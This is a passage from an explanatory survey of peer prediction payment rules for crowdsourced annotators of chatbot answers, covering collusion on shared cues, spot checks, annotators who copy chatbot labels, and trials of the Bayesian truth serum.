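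2. The requester divides the tasks into two groups and makes a table for each, counting how often each pair of reports occurred.
3. The requester multiplies the determinants of the two tables and pays the annotator in proportion to the result.

Adjusted for the number of tasks, each determinant averages 0.04 when both annotators are honest, and their product averages 0.0016. The product is also positive on average for two annotators with opposite tastes, because both determinants then tend to be negative. These annotators can therefore earn money without hiding their disagreement.

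If an annotator hides half of the flaws she finds, each determinant is halved on average, and her expected pay falls to a quarter. In general, altering her reports multiplies the expected determinant by a number between -1 and 1, which is 1 or -1 only if she consistently relabels the answers. Her peer's alterations multiply it by another number in that range, which she cannot influence. So whatever her peer does, she cannot expect to earn more than she would by being honest.

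Kong calls a payment rule dominantly truthful if it meets two conditions. First, honesty must maximize an annotator's expected pay whatever plans the others follow. Second, if she believes that at least one peer with related signals is honest, honesty must pay her strictly more than any plan other than relabeling. Flat pay meets only the first condition. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) builds practical payment rules from polynomial measures other than the determinant.

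A dominantly truthful rule need not be informed truthful, because annotators might all earn more under some other combination of plans. Kong's rule is both, but these guarantees apply only to annotators who already have their signals. If nobody else reads, an annotator earns nothing from reading, and Kong notes that no rule can then motivate her to do so.

### The variance of the determinant rule

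Guarantees that need only a few tasks make pay very uneven. With four answers in two groups of two, a group's determinant is zero unless each annotator gives two different reports within that group. In the running example, both determinants are nonzero in only about 2 percent of cases. To average $2 for reading four answers, an honest annotator would have to receive about $312 for 13 of every 1,000 sets, owe about $312 for six, and get nothing for the rest.

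Adding tasks makes payments less variable, but slowly. With 100 shared answers, the standard deviation of an honest annotator's pay is still about as large as the average payment. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) studies how fast the variance can fall as tasks are added and how many tasks an estimate needs at minimum. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures* proves that no useful dominantly truthful rule can work with fewer tasks than Kong's needs, and that no such rule exists if the two annotators choose from different numbers of possible answers.

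A requester can also use the determinant payments to find the best annotators. Kong proved that if at least three annotators give informative reports and their errors are independent, the annotators whose reports are more closely related to the truth earn more on average.

### Correcting a noisy answer key

Another approach treats the peer's report as an answer key with known flaws. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, borrowed it from methods for training machine learning models on mislabeled data. Suppose S(good) and S(bad) are the scores that an annotator's report would earn if the requester knew the chatbot's answer to be good or bad. Let a be the chance that the peer flags a good answer and b the chance that he accepts a bad one. The annotator then receives

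[(1 - b) × S(good) - a × S(bad)] / (1 - a - b) if the peer accepts the answer, and

[(1 - a) × S(bad) - b × S(good)] / (1 - a - b) if he flags it.

In the running example, a is 0.1 and b is 0.4, so the payment is 1.2 × S(good) - 0.2 × S(bad) when the peer accepts the answer and 1.8 × S(bad) - 0.8 × S(good) when the peer rejects it. If the answer is good, the peer accepts it 90 percent of the time, and the average payment is S(good). If it is bad, the average is S(bad). The annotator therefore expects the same score as if the requester could check the answer, so any score that would reward honest reports checked against the truth also rewards them here.

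The requester can estimate the error rates from how often pairs and trios of annotators agree. In the running example, one annotator accepts an answer 80 percent of the time, two both accept it 68 percent of the time, and three all accept it 59.6 percent. Liu and Chen proved that only one combination of error rates and share of good answers fits three such numbers, provided the requester knows whether more than half of the answers are good. Without that knowledge, the requester could not tell honest reports from swapped ones. If everyone always clicks "acceptable", the estimated error rates add up to 1, and the requester pays nothing.

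Liu and Chen call the full method the uniform dominant truth serum. On seven sets of human judgments with known answers, its scores ranked people much as scores based on those answers did. It needs many tasks and many annotators, with three reports on each task. It also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. If many of them overlook the same kind of flaw, the requester will take their shared mistake for accuracy.

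### Annotators who learn from their pay

The running example shows why honesty survived better under multi-task rules in the simulations by Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes. Suppose again some annotators are honest and the rest always click "acceptable". Under the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh, an honest annotator averages 0.08 against an honest peer and zero against a careless one, while careless annotators always average zero. If reading takes no effort, honesty earns more as soon as anyone else is honest. Under the first peer prediction rule, 69 percent of annotators had to be honest before honesty earned more.

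If reading takes effort and the requester pays twice the minimum, reading is worthwhile under the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh only when more than 50 percent of annotators are honest, compared with 84 percent under the first rule. Under the peer truth serum, reading is worthwhile on average whatever share of annotators is honest, because a match on a flag pays more as flags become rarer.

But annotators may not notice this advantage. If only 5 percent are honest, an honest annotator matches another annotator's flag about once in 250 answers. Someone who judges by her earnings might stop reading long before she receives the large payment.

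### Making the whole range of payments favor honesty

All of these guarantees are about average pay, but some annotators dislike risk, and others work toward a bonus that only the top scorers receive. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) therefore seek a stronger guarantee in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. If her peer is honest, an annotator should be at least as likely to reach any given score by being honest as by following any other strategy. Honesty is then best for everyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whatever their attitude to risk.

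The earlier rules don't offer this guarantee in general. Under the peer truth serum, the highest payment in the running example goes to annotators who match on a flag. An honest annotator has an 8 percent chance of receiving it for a given answer, while one who flags everything has a 20 percent chance. Flagging everything earns less on average, but an annotator who cares only about the highest payment will still do it.

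Correlated Agreement can also make honest work riskier than clicking without reading. Suppose two annotators judge the same two answers, and the requester uses each answer once for the reward and once for the deduction. An honest annotator gets the lowest possible score about 3 percent of the time, while one who always clicks "acceptable" always scores exactly zero. An annotator who dreads losses might therefore prefer not to read the answers.

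Miller and colleagues suggested lottery tickets for people who dislike risk. Zhang and colleagues show that lotteries restore the guarantee for anyone who prefers higher scores. The requester converts the annotator's total score into a probability and pays a fixed prize with that probability. There are only two possible outcomes, so she does best by maximizing her chance of the prize.

A single lottery discards much of the requester's information about an annotator's work. Zhang and colleagues measure this loss by the drop in a rule's sensitivity, which is how strongly the expected score responds to effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. For output agreement on 100 tasks, one lottery reduces sensitivity by a factor of ten. Separate lotteries on small groups of tasks recover part of the loss, but Correlated Agreement still loses half of its original sensitivity.

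Zhang and colleagues designed enforced agreement, a method for questions with two possible answers that needs no lottery. The requester fixes in advance how many flags each annotator's reports will contain for scoring. If she flags too few answers, the requester changes some of her other reports, chosen at random, to flags. If she flags too many, the requester changes some flags to "acceptable". Her score is the number of matches with her peer.

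Suppose the target is 20 flags in 100 answers. If an honest annotator flags exactly 20, she expects 80 × 0.85 + 20 × 0.40 = 76 matches. If she clicks "acceptable" on everything, the requester changes 20 randomly chosen reports to flags, and she expects 80 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.20 = 68. She can no longer gain by giving the common answer more often, because the requester controls how often it appears. As long as signals are positively correlated, the stronger guarantee holds for any target, so the requester doesn't have to know how common flaws are.

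Zhang and colleagues compared the costs of these methods in simulations based on real judgments of whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis. Each of 50 simulated annotators judged 50 of 500 items. Combining enforced agreement with a bonus for high scorers produced a given level of effort for less money than any other combination they tried. The simulated annotators chose their effort to maximize expected earnings minus the cost of that effort, so the result does not show how real people would respond.

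Enforced agreement loses the stronger guarantee when there are more than two possible answers. The most sensitive method that kept it was a version of the peer truth serum with lotteries. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to rankings.

### Similar tasks, enough tasks and one plan for all of them

Multi-task rules replace the assumption of a common prior with the assumptions that there are enough tasks and that annotators overlap on some of them. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needs only two tasks per annotator, with one in common. Kong's rule needs two annotators to share at least four tasks if each task has two possible answers, or ten if answers are on a five-point scale. The requester has to pay for at least two judgments of every shared task.

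Some rules also assume that each annotator follows the same plan on every task. Suppose two annotators see the same answers in the same order, and both accept the first half and flag the second half without reading. They agree on every shared answer, but their judgments of two different answers match only about half the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, each would earn about 0.5 points per answer, six times what they would earn by judging honestly. The requester can prevent this by giving each annotator the tasks in a separate random order.

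Under rules such as Correlated Agreement, expected pay is a simple sum over pairs of reports. Shnayder and his coauthors proved that annotators gain nothing under these rules by varying their plan from task to task, provided the tasks are randomly ordered. The proof does not cover Kong's rule, which multiplies the results of different tasks, so Kong has to assume that each annotator uses a single plan for every task. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) studies Kong's rule when annotators can see every task before choosing all their reports together.

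Kong, and Liu and Chen, can call honesty dominant only because they assume that peers follow a single plan across all tasks. If peers could follow any combination of plans, task by task, one combination would produce exactly the reports they end up giving. Jurca and Faltings had proved that no rule can make honesty strictly better than lying for an annotator who knows those reports. Liu and Chen proved that honesty therefore cannot be strictly dominant without some such restriction. Their guarantee is weaker than the one for forecasts scored against a real outcome.

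Finally, the tasks must look alike until an annotator has formed her opinion. Radanovic and colleagues warn that workers who can tell tasks apart by some other feature could use it to collude, and they advise requesters to group tasks that are very similar on the surface. If a batch mixed recipes with computer code, for example, annotators could collude by accepting every recipe and flagging every piece of code, even if the tasks came in random order.

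## Shared cues and the case for spot checks, 2016 to 2026

Even very similar tasks differ in ways that annotators can see at a glance. Chatbot answers, for example, differ in length, in whether they use bullet points and in how confident they sound. Annotators can easily sort answers by such a feature, and they will all sort them alike. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argued in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that these shared cues are a problem for any rule that pays people only for how their reports compare with other people's.

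Their main example is peer grading, where a student who glances at an essay sees its length, formatting and grammatical mistakes without following the argument. In their model, each person can choose between two signals about an item. One is the careful judgment the requester wants, which takes effort. The other is a cue such as length, which takes none. For simplicity, they assume that everyone reads the cue identically and that it is unrelated to quality, but they say their results extend to cues that are partly related to quality or take some effort.

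### What a shared cue earns

Suppose that 80 percent of the chatbot's answers end with a neat summary, and that good and bad answers are equally likely to have one. Annotators could accept every answer with a summary and flag the rest. Under the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh, which subtracts chance agreement, they match on every shared answer and on 68 percent of pairs of different answers. Each earns 1 - 0.68 = 0.32 points per answer, while honest annotators earn 0.08. The deduction works against annotators who always give the same report, but these annotators vary their reports from answer to answer.

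Other rules also pay more for following the cue:

| Rule | Average score if all are honest | Average score if all follow the cue |
|---|---|---|
| First peer prediction rule, quadratic score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Peer truth serum, with α at 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Kong's determinant rule | 0.0016 | 0.0256 |

Honesty is still an equilibrium under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, because someone who follows the cue while everyone else is honest averages zero. But a lone honest annotator also averages zero when everyone else follows the cue. In a mixed group, honesty earns more than following the cue only when over 80 percent of annotators are honest, even if reading takes no effort. If reading takes effort and the requester pays twice the minimum, the share has to be above 90 percent, compared with only 50 percent when the other annotators always clicked "acceptable".

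Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that a rule that calculates pay from reports alone, without knowing the prior, cannot guarantee that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium. Reports do not reveal which signal an annotator used, careful judgment or a shared cue. If a rule pays more for one pattern of reports than for another, then on some tasks the cue produces a better-paid pattern than careful judgment does. Even if both produce the same pattern, annotators prefer the cue because it saves them the effort of reading. The guarantees of earlier rules do not contradict this result, because they assume that each annotator has only one signal per item.

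### When the cue is a guess about the requester

A shared guess about what the requester wants to hear works the same way. Annotators read the same instructions and see the same examples, so they may well form the same guess without effort. Suppose they suspect that the company is proud of its chatbot's friendly tone and wants them to accept friendly answers. If 80 percent of answers are friendly, annotators who act on this guess match every time and earn 0.32 points. They earn this as long as they share the guess, even if it is wrong about the company and irrelevant to the quality of the answers.

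The guesses don't always have to match. Honest annotators agree on 76 percent of shared answers. If annotators who guess also accept 80 percent of answers, they earn more than honest ones once their guesses agree more than 76 percent of the time. Annotators who accept everything because they guess that the company wants them to still earn nothing under a multi-task rule.

Peer-based pay can therefore reward annotators for pleasing the requester even if nobody threatens to reject their work. Flat pay does not stop them from guessing, but it pays nothing extra when their guesses match. This follows from the payment formulas, which do not show how often real annotators would settle on such a guess.

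### Paying for agreement with a trusted evaluator

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose comparing annotators with a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, instead of with each other. The requester asks the evaluator to judge a random sample of the items. Annotators earn more on those items if they agree with the evaluator, and they earn a fixed amount for every other report. They don't know in advance which reports the requester will check. Since their pay does not depend on what other annotators do, honesty can be a dominant strategy rather than just an equilibrium. The researchers report that a peer grading system of this kind worked well in a large class over three years.

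Peer prediction is not necessarily a better way to pay for unchecked reports than a fixed amount. Suppose the time an annotator spends reading is worth 50 cents to her and a point is worth $25, so her reading time is worth 0.02 points. The trusted evaluator is as accurate as a careful annotator, and the requester subtracts chance agreement on checked answers too. A careful annotator then averages 0.08 points on a checked answer, and one who follows the cue averages zero. If the requester pays a fixed amount for the other answers, reading is worthwhile when more than 25 percent of answers are checked.

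Now suppose the requester pays for unchecked answers by the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh. If everyone is honest, each annotator gains 0.06 points per answer, which is 0.08 in pay minus 0.02 for the effort of reading. If everyone follows the cue, each gains 0.32 points per unchecked answer. The honest equilibrium pays better than the cue-following one only if the requester checks more than 81 percent of answers. Making each point worth ten times as much lowers the required share to 2.5 percent with flat pay, but only to about 76 percent with peer prediction.

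Under the general theorem, peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed if annotators would rather report the cue than their honest judgment when reading takes no effort and the requester checks nothing. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown showed that this condition holds for all the rules they knew of that work without the prior and with as few as three people. Their result assumes that the cue splits the items evenly and, for rules that use forecasts, that the scoring rule is symmetric. Peer prediction gives annotators a reason to do what the group does, so if the group follows a cue, the checks have to outweigh that reason as well as the effort of reading.

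The number of checks needed depends on the requester's goal. The theorem concerns how many are needed to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. A requester who only needs honesty to be one equilibrium among several needs no checks in this example, because the 0.08 points already outweigh the effort of reading. The stricter standard matters if annotators tend to find the most profitable plan. Many players in the trick-or-treat experiment did, though colluding was easier for them than it would be for most annotators.

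The theorem also counts only the number of spot checks and treats rewards as free, which suits grades or badges better than cash. It assumes that the trusted evaluator, who may make mistakes, is unbiased. It also assumes that careful work on a checked item earns more than reporting the cue, by enough to cover the effort.

### Which answers to check

This last assumption can fail, or become expensive to meet, if nearly all the checked answers are good. Suppose the requester knows the true quality of the checked answers and pays a bonus for each correct report. If 80 percent of the answers are good, an annotator who accepts everything without reading is right 80 percent of the time. A careful annotator who correctly judges 90 percent of good answers and 60 percent of bad ones is right 84 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84). If only half are good, the annotator who doesn't read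 is right 50 percent of the time and the careful one 75 percent.

If the requester checks 5 percent of answers, the bonus must be at least $250 in the first case and $40 in the second to make 50 cents' worth of reading worthwhile. Averaged over all answers, the bonuses cost $10.50 per answer in the first case and $1.50 in the second. Checking fewer answers does not change these averages, because each bonus must be larger. A requester who cannot choose which answers to check can subtract chance agreement instead, which reduces the average cost from $10.50 to about $3.60 if payments cannot be negative.

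To make half of the checked answers bad, the requester has to know which answers are bad before annotators see them. This usually means mixing in items that someone has already judged, but workers may recognize these items. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who pool what they have seen can identify the test questions, because any set of them is limited in size. A fresh random sample that an evaluator judges afterward is safe from this attack, but it will contain few bad answers if most of the chatbot's answers are good.

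Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown suggested that a requester might save effort by letting people's reports determine how likely a check is. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, solve a related problem, in which students report their own exam scores and a teacher can retest some of them. In one version of their method, the teacher gives everyone at least 50 percent and retests nobody who claims less. A student who claims 80 percent is retested with probability 0.375 and gets zero if she lied. A liar can therefore expect 0.625 × 80 = 50 percent, which she could have had without lying. No method is more efficient when retests are perfectly accurate. Annotation differs from this problem because annotators have to work to form an opinion, while students already know how good they are.

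### When nobody has a trusted answer

Some judgments have no correct answer for a trusted evaluator to give. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give the example of a diner's experience at a restaurant. Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, add that the requester has to work out which evaluators to trust and pay them.

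An evaluator may also have tastes. If she likes bullet points, annotators who learn this can earn more by accepting answers with bullet points than by saying what they think. The requester's staff are the obvious people to do the checking, so spot checks could lead annotators to guess what the requester wants, which the checks were supposed to prevent. This is hard to avoid when people are asked which answer they prefer, because two careful people can honestly disagree.

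Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study this problem for preference labels. In their model, the company estimates an annotator's effort from n checked items and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough. Because people's tastes differ, it is hard to tell a careful annotator from a careless one, so they recommend checking comparisons that have a nearly certain answer and look like ordinary ones. They also prove that the company's loss from not observing effort directly shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), because annotators adjust their effort to the test. Checking 100 items instead of 25 reduces the loss by a little more than half.

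But nearly certain comparisons may be easy ones. If the clearly better answer is usually also the longer one, an annotator who looks only at length will pass the checks. To catch annotators who rely on a cue, the checks have to include items on which the cue is wrong.

### Measuring peer prediction against spot checks

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They define a rule's spot-check equivalence as the share of tasks a requester would have to check against the truth to motivate people equally well. A value of 0 means the rule is no better than checking nothing, and a value of 1 means it is as good as checking everything.

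In a simulation, 50 annotators each judged 50 of 500 tasks with four possible answers. The requester ranked annotators by score and paid each one for every person they outscored. Output agreement and the peer truth serum sustained effort at 60 percent of the maximum better than checking 60 percent of tasks did, while Correlated Agreement was slightly less effective than checking 50 percent. All the peer rules were much less effective at sustaining low effort, because annotators' peers were then unreliable. Correlated Agreement improved when each annotator did more tasks. Kong's determinant rule did poorly because its scores were noisy.

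These simulations leave out the problem that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown raised. The simulated annotators had no shared cue to agree on, those who made less effort gave more random answers, and everyone reported honestly. This helps explain why output agreement did so well.

Xu and colleagues trace the disagreement to three assumptions in the earlier paper. It adds up payments task by task, although paying by rank can motivate effort for less money. It fixes the size of the payments, although a requester who pays more can check less. It also assumes that everyone reads the cue identically. They note that the theorem's condition, that the cue beats honesty even when effort is no burden, already implies a spot-check equivalence of zero. But they concede that the criticism may be very strong wherever there are cues that are easy to judge. In their example, people who label chatbot answers can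 judge how authoritative an answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true.

Annotators may also care whether their own pay was fair, not just whether the rule is fair on average. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) introduced the term measurement integrity for how reliably payments reflect the quality of each person's reports. They note that a student with an 80 percent chance of an A and a 20 percent chance of an F is not in the same position as one who is certain to get a B.

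Burrell and Schoenebeck tested peer prediction rules on simulated classes and on 10,857 peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. Most of the rules tracked the quality of students' grading poorly compared with simple baselines, such as penalizing students for the squared distance between the grade they gave and the average. The rules that tracked quality best were also easy to exploit by reporting strategically. Adding a statistical model of each grader's bias and reliability improved some rules on both counts. Burrell and Schoenebeck left shared cues to later work.

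Xu and colleagues proved that, in a large group with normally distributed scores, a rule's measurement integrity rises with its sensitivity to effort. A requester who has tasks with known answers can therefore use measurement integrity to estimate a rule's spot-check equivalence before adopting it.

### Annotators who want to do damage

Schoenebeck and colleagues designed rules for a crowd in which a small minority colludes to spoil the data and doesn't care about money, while everyone else wants to earn as much as possible. The requester calculates payments and combines the reports using a learning algorithm that tolerates some corrupted data. With enough tasks and annotators, honesty is then close to the best-paid equilibrium whatever the saboteurs do. The tolerance can be small, since one of the mathematical results behind the method allows at most one corrupted batch of data in 900. The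 method also assumes one signal per task, so it does not protect against a majority that follows a cue.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) also uses a few trusted judgments. A manager wants to pick out nearly all the good items in a collection, but only some raters are reliable and the others may collude. The manager has to judge only a small number of items, and that number does not grow with the size of the collection. It roughly quadruples each time the manager halves the share of bad items allowed among those selected. The method selects items but does not set anyone's pay.

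### Paying for what the cue leaves out

A requester who knows the cue can remove the reward for following it. In the running example, the requester would calculate chance agreement separately for answers with a summary and answers without one. Annotators who follow the cue then agree as often when they judge different answers as when they judge the same one, so they earn nothing. Honest annotators still earn 0.08, because their judgments don't depend on the summary.

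Comparing only essays that share a cue lowers the pay of honest annotators when the cue is related to quality. Kong and Schoenebeck give an example in which half of all essays are good, half are well written and half are long. Writing matches quality in 80 percent of essays, while length is unrelated to either. Graders judge quality correctly 70 percent of the time, writing 90 percent of the time and length every time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule, they would earn 0.50 by judging length, 0.32 by judging writing and 0.08 by judging quality. If the requester compared only essays of the same length and writing quality, graders who used either cue would earn nothing, and those who judged quality would earn about 0.05 instead of 0.08.

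Kong and Schoenebeck let the graders supply the cues. Each grader gives her own evaluation and can also predict what a hastier grader would have said, for example after checking only the grammar. The requester pays more for information that is harder to get, and only for what it adds to the easier information. This relies on careful people knowing what careless people think, which is often plausible. For example, someone who has looked up which US state is closest to Africa knows that the answer is Maine and that most people will guess Florida.

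The requester must either know in advance which signals are more valuable or infer this from each person's reports on many tasks. This extra information lets the method get around the impossibility result, which applies to rules that treat all signals alike. A cue that nobody has reported or thought of can still serve as a basis for agreement.

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) applies a similar idea to written reviews. A hasty reviewer of a scientific paper may read only the introduction. The requester also has the introduction, and can treat it as a known synopsis that contains all the information such a reviewer has about the paper.

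### Annotators who submit chatbot answers

Annotators can now get a cue by asking a chatbot for the label. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which up to 40 percent of workers on Mechanical Turk used language models for a text summarization task. Two annotators who consult the same chatbot will often agree, even when careful people would not. Because a label is just a click, the requester can't check the writing style for signs of a machine.

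One solution is for the requester to ask a chatbot for labels too, then apply Correlated Agreement separately to each group of items that the chatbot gave the same label. Annotators who copy a chatbot earn little if the requester's chatbot labels explain most of their agreement with each other. An honest annotator may often agree with the chatbot, but she earns only for agreement with her peers that the chatbot's labels don't explain.

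Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the idea on human labels for 3,459 social media comments, which workers had rated as hateful, offensive or toxic, and for 10,461 comparisons between two chatbot answers. They also collected labels from five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to those of human labelers than two experts' labels were to each other. When they accounted for a second, independent set of GPT-4 labels, the relationship between the two experts' labels was the stronger one.

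This protects against annotators who copy the chatbot on some items and do honest work on the rest, but only if the requester uses the same model as the annotators. Protecting against every strategy would require the requester's labels to explain nearly all the agreement between chatbots, and in the tests they did not. An annotator could still profit by forming her own opinion and combining it with the chatbot's, though few people would put in that much effort to cheat.

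To test whether the scores could identify cheaters, Zhang, Pang and colleagues replaced some of the human labelers with simulated cheaters that copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. On the comparisons of chatbot answers, a randomly chosen human scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater 85 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent under ordinary Correlated Agreement and 65 percent under output agreement. The improvement was much smaller for toxic comments, from 89 to 91 percent. Older methods did well when few annotators copied a chatbot or when the copiers used different chatbots, because their answers then differed from most of the others. The test measured only detection, and nobody was paid by these scores.

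Chatbots can also influence annotators who don't intend to cheat. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks, some annotators saw a language model's suggested labels. These annotators worked no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions, so the labels as a whole moved toward the model's. A model looked much more accurate when evaluated against these labels than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions.

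The correction for chatbot labels assumes that human judgment is the standard. Zhang, Pang and colleagues warn that if language models become much better than people at a task, the agreement that remains among humans may consist of shared mistakes, which the requester would be paying for.

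## Trials with survey respondents, crowd workers and students, 2011 to 2025

In the trick-or-treat experiment, players could see what each claim would pay, and few groups on peer-based pay settled on honest claims. Researchers who test the Bayesian truth serum (BTS) usually hide the formula. They tell participants that an algorithm will score their answers and that honest answers earn the most. Prelec suggested this approach.

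Lehmann objects that such trials test the announcement and not the payment rule. He calls the announcement "the intimidation method", though a more neutral name is honesty assurance. Participants who never see a score cannot react to the formula behind it, so if the researchers kept the announcement but secretly drew lots for the bonus, participants would have no reason to answer differently.

The assurance may also be false, because under BTS honesty pays best only if the other participants are honest and the theory's assumptions hold, which researchers can't guarantee in advance. Lehmann compares the assurance to the "bogus pipeline", an old technique in which psychologists attach people to a fake lie detector. He warns that participants who hear such claims too often may learn to distrust researchers' instructions.

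The trials also measure different things. A payment rule that makes people more honest may not make them work harder or judge better.

### Claiming to know made-up names

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) measured honesty by asking people which names and terms they recognized. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to recognize one was exaggerating, careless or mistaken.

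In the first experiment, 133 people at two universities said whether they recognized each of 72 items and estimated how many others would. Weaver and Prelec told the BTS groups that the scoring rewarded honesty, that an MIT professor had invented it and that *Science* had published it, and promised $25 each to the top-scoring third. In the comparison groups, they simply asked for honest answers and promised $25 each to a random third. Some participants in each arm also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize, which gave them a reason to lie.

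The second experiment, with 117 undergraduates, took place online. The BTS groups earned $1.50 times their score on each of 60 items, the comparison groups earned a flat 25 cents per item, and everyone saw their earnings after each answer. The reward for claiming an item rose to 25 cents. Participants claimed to recognize the following shares of the items:

| | Experiment 1: real | Experiment 1: made-up | Experiment 2: real | Experiment 2: made-up |
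|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 58% | 20% | 58% | 24% |
| Flat pay and a reward for each claim | 71% | 42% | 77% | 55% |
| BTS | 57% | 14% | 54% | 13% |
| BTS and a reward for each claim | 57% | 14% | 56% | 16% |

The reward for claims more than doubled the share of false ones on flat pay but made almost no difference under BTS. The BTS groups still claimed nearly as many real items as people on flat pay who had no reason to exaggerate, so they were not simply denying everything. They also took longer over the first survey (7 minutes 23 seconds versus 6 minutes 28 seconds), so part of the improvement may have come from greater care.

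Some participants still made false claims under BTS. In the second experiment, 54 percent of those who had BTS and no reward for claims said they knew the invented grammatical term "interjunction", and 43 percent said they knew a third *Sister Act* film, which was never made. Weaver and Prelec think that many of them sincerely confused these with real items that sounded similar, a mistake that paying for honesty does not correct.

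In the first experiment, the assurance held for made-up items in the group that had BTS and no reward for claims. Claiming a made-up item scored -0.99 on average, and denying it scored 0.34. Weaver and Prelec then applied the same formula to the people on flat pay who earned 10 cents per claim and had heard nothing about scores. In that group, claiming a made-up item would have scored 0.23 and denying it only 0.08, so BTS would have rewarded exaggeration when it was common. The assurance may have been true partly because most people believed it and were honest.

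### Coins and dice

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), ran much larger trials on Mechanical Turk. In the first, people tossed a coin five times in private, reported the results and earned a cent for each "heads". Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but honest reports would have averaged 50 percent heads. The 2,032 people in the comparison group reported 57 percent. Another 1,822 people, who received an honesty assurance and the prospect of a 50-cent bonus for the top-scoring third, reported 53 percent.

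In the second trial, 3,007 people rolled a die five times and earned a cent for every point they reported. One group received only the assurance, while another could also see the current BTS score next to each possible answer. Both groups' reports looked more honest than the comparison group's, and the two did not differ significantly in how often they reported each number. Some people in every group still claimed to have rolled five sixes. Frank and colleagues also ran comparison groups whose pay matched what BTS participants could expect, and found no gain in honesty from the extra money.

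Under BTS theory, people have no reason to be honest about a coin toss. Someone who tosses a fair coin learns nothing about anyone else's result, so honest people should make the same forecast whether they toss heads or tails, and BTS cannot reward them for revealing which side came up. Frank and colleagues found that people who reported more heads also forecast more heads from others, and they took this as a sign that BTS's basic assumption held. But people who cheat and expect others to cheat would produce the same pattern. Lehmann adds that participants had no reason to toss the coin at all, because everyone knows the odds. The coin trial is good evidence that an honesty assurance, together with a possible bonus, reduces lying for small gains, but it provides no evidence about the BTS formula.

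### Admissions and opinions

Researchers have also used the assurance when asking embarrassing questions, for which they usually cannot know the true distribution of answers. In 2012, John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists whether they had engaged in any of ten questionable research practices. According to Lehmann, the researchers told one randomly chosen group that BTS rewards truthful answers and gave them a link to Prelec's paper. The psychologists stayed anonymous, and the rewards went to charities. Those who received the assurance admitted to slightly more misconduct than the rest.

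Lehmann finds a contradiction in the design. BTS theory assumes that the other participants are honest, but the survey also asked how many offenders would admit what they had done, so the researchers expected some participants to lie. He raises a similar doubt about a 2014 study by Loughran and colleagues, in which people who received the assurance reported a greater willingness to commit offenses. The theory would apply only if people estimated how common an offense such as drunk driving is from their own conduct alone.

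Both studies treat more admissions as a sign of greater honesty. This is plausible when the answer is shameful and nobody has a reason to invent it, but with opinions it is harder to tell which answer is honest.

Schoenegger, a philosopher and economist, had found in an earlier study that BTS changed people's answers to four of seven philosophical questions. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), tried to replicate this in a registered report, a study whose design and analysis reviewers approve before the researchers collect any data. They put the same questions, on topics such as torture and free choice, to 706 people in the United Kingdom. Each person received £1.15 and belonged to one of four groups:

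- The flat-pay group answered the seven questions and afterward forecast other people's answers.
- The extra-money group did the same, but the instructions promised £1 to the third of participants with the best "quality score".
- The forecasting group forecast others' answers alongside each of their own, with no bonus.
- The BTS group did this too, received the honesty assurance and could win £1 by scoring in the top third.

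The first two groups made their forecasts at the end so that every group would take about the same time.

The BTS group's answers did not differ significantly from the flat-pay group's on any question, although one question came very close (p = 0.007006, against a threshold of 0.007). Schoenegger and Verheyen measured differences by Cramér's V, which is 0 when two groups' answers have the same distribution. It averaged 0.087, down from 0.117 in the original study. With groups of this size, chance would produce differences about that large. The researchers planned the study to detect effects of 0.1 or more and reserve judgment about smaller ones.

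Tests that allowed for chance variation in both groups found no significant differences between any of the four groups. The BTS group differed from the extra-money group on two questions and from the forecasting group on one, but only in tests that treated one group's answers as a fixed standard, although those answers also came from a small sample. The second study used the same questions as the first, except that one rating scale went from five points to seven. Lehmann writes incorrectly that the questions were different, which would make the failure to replicate hard to interpret.

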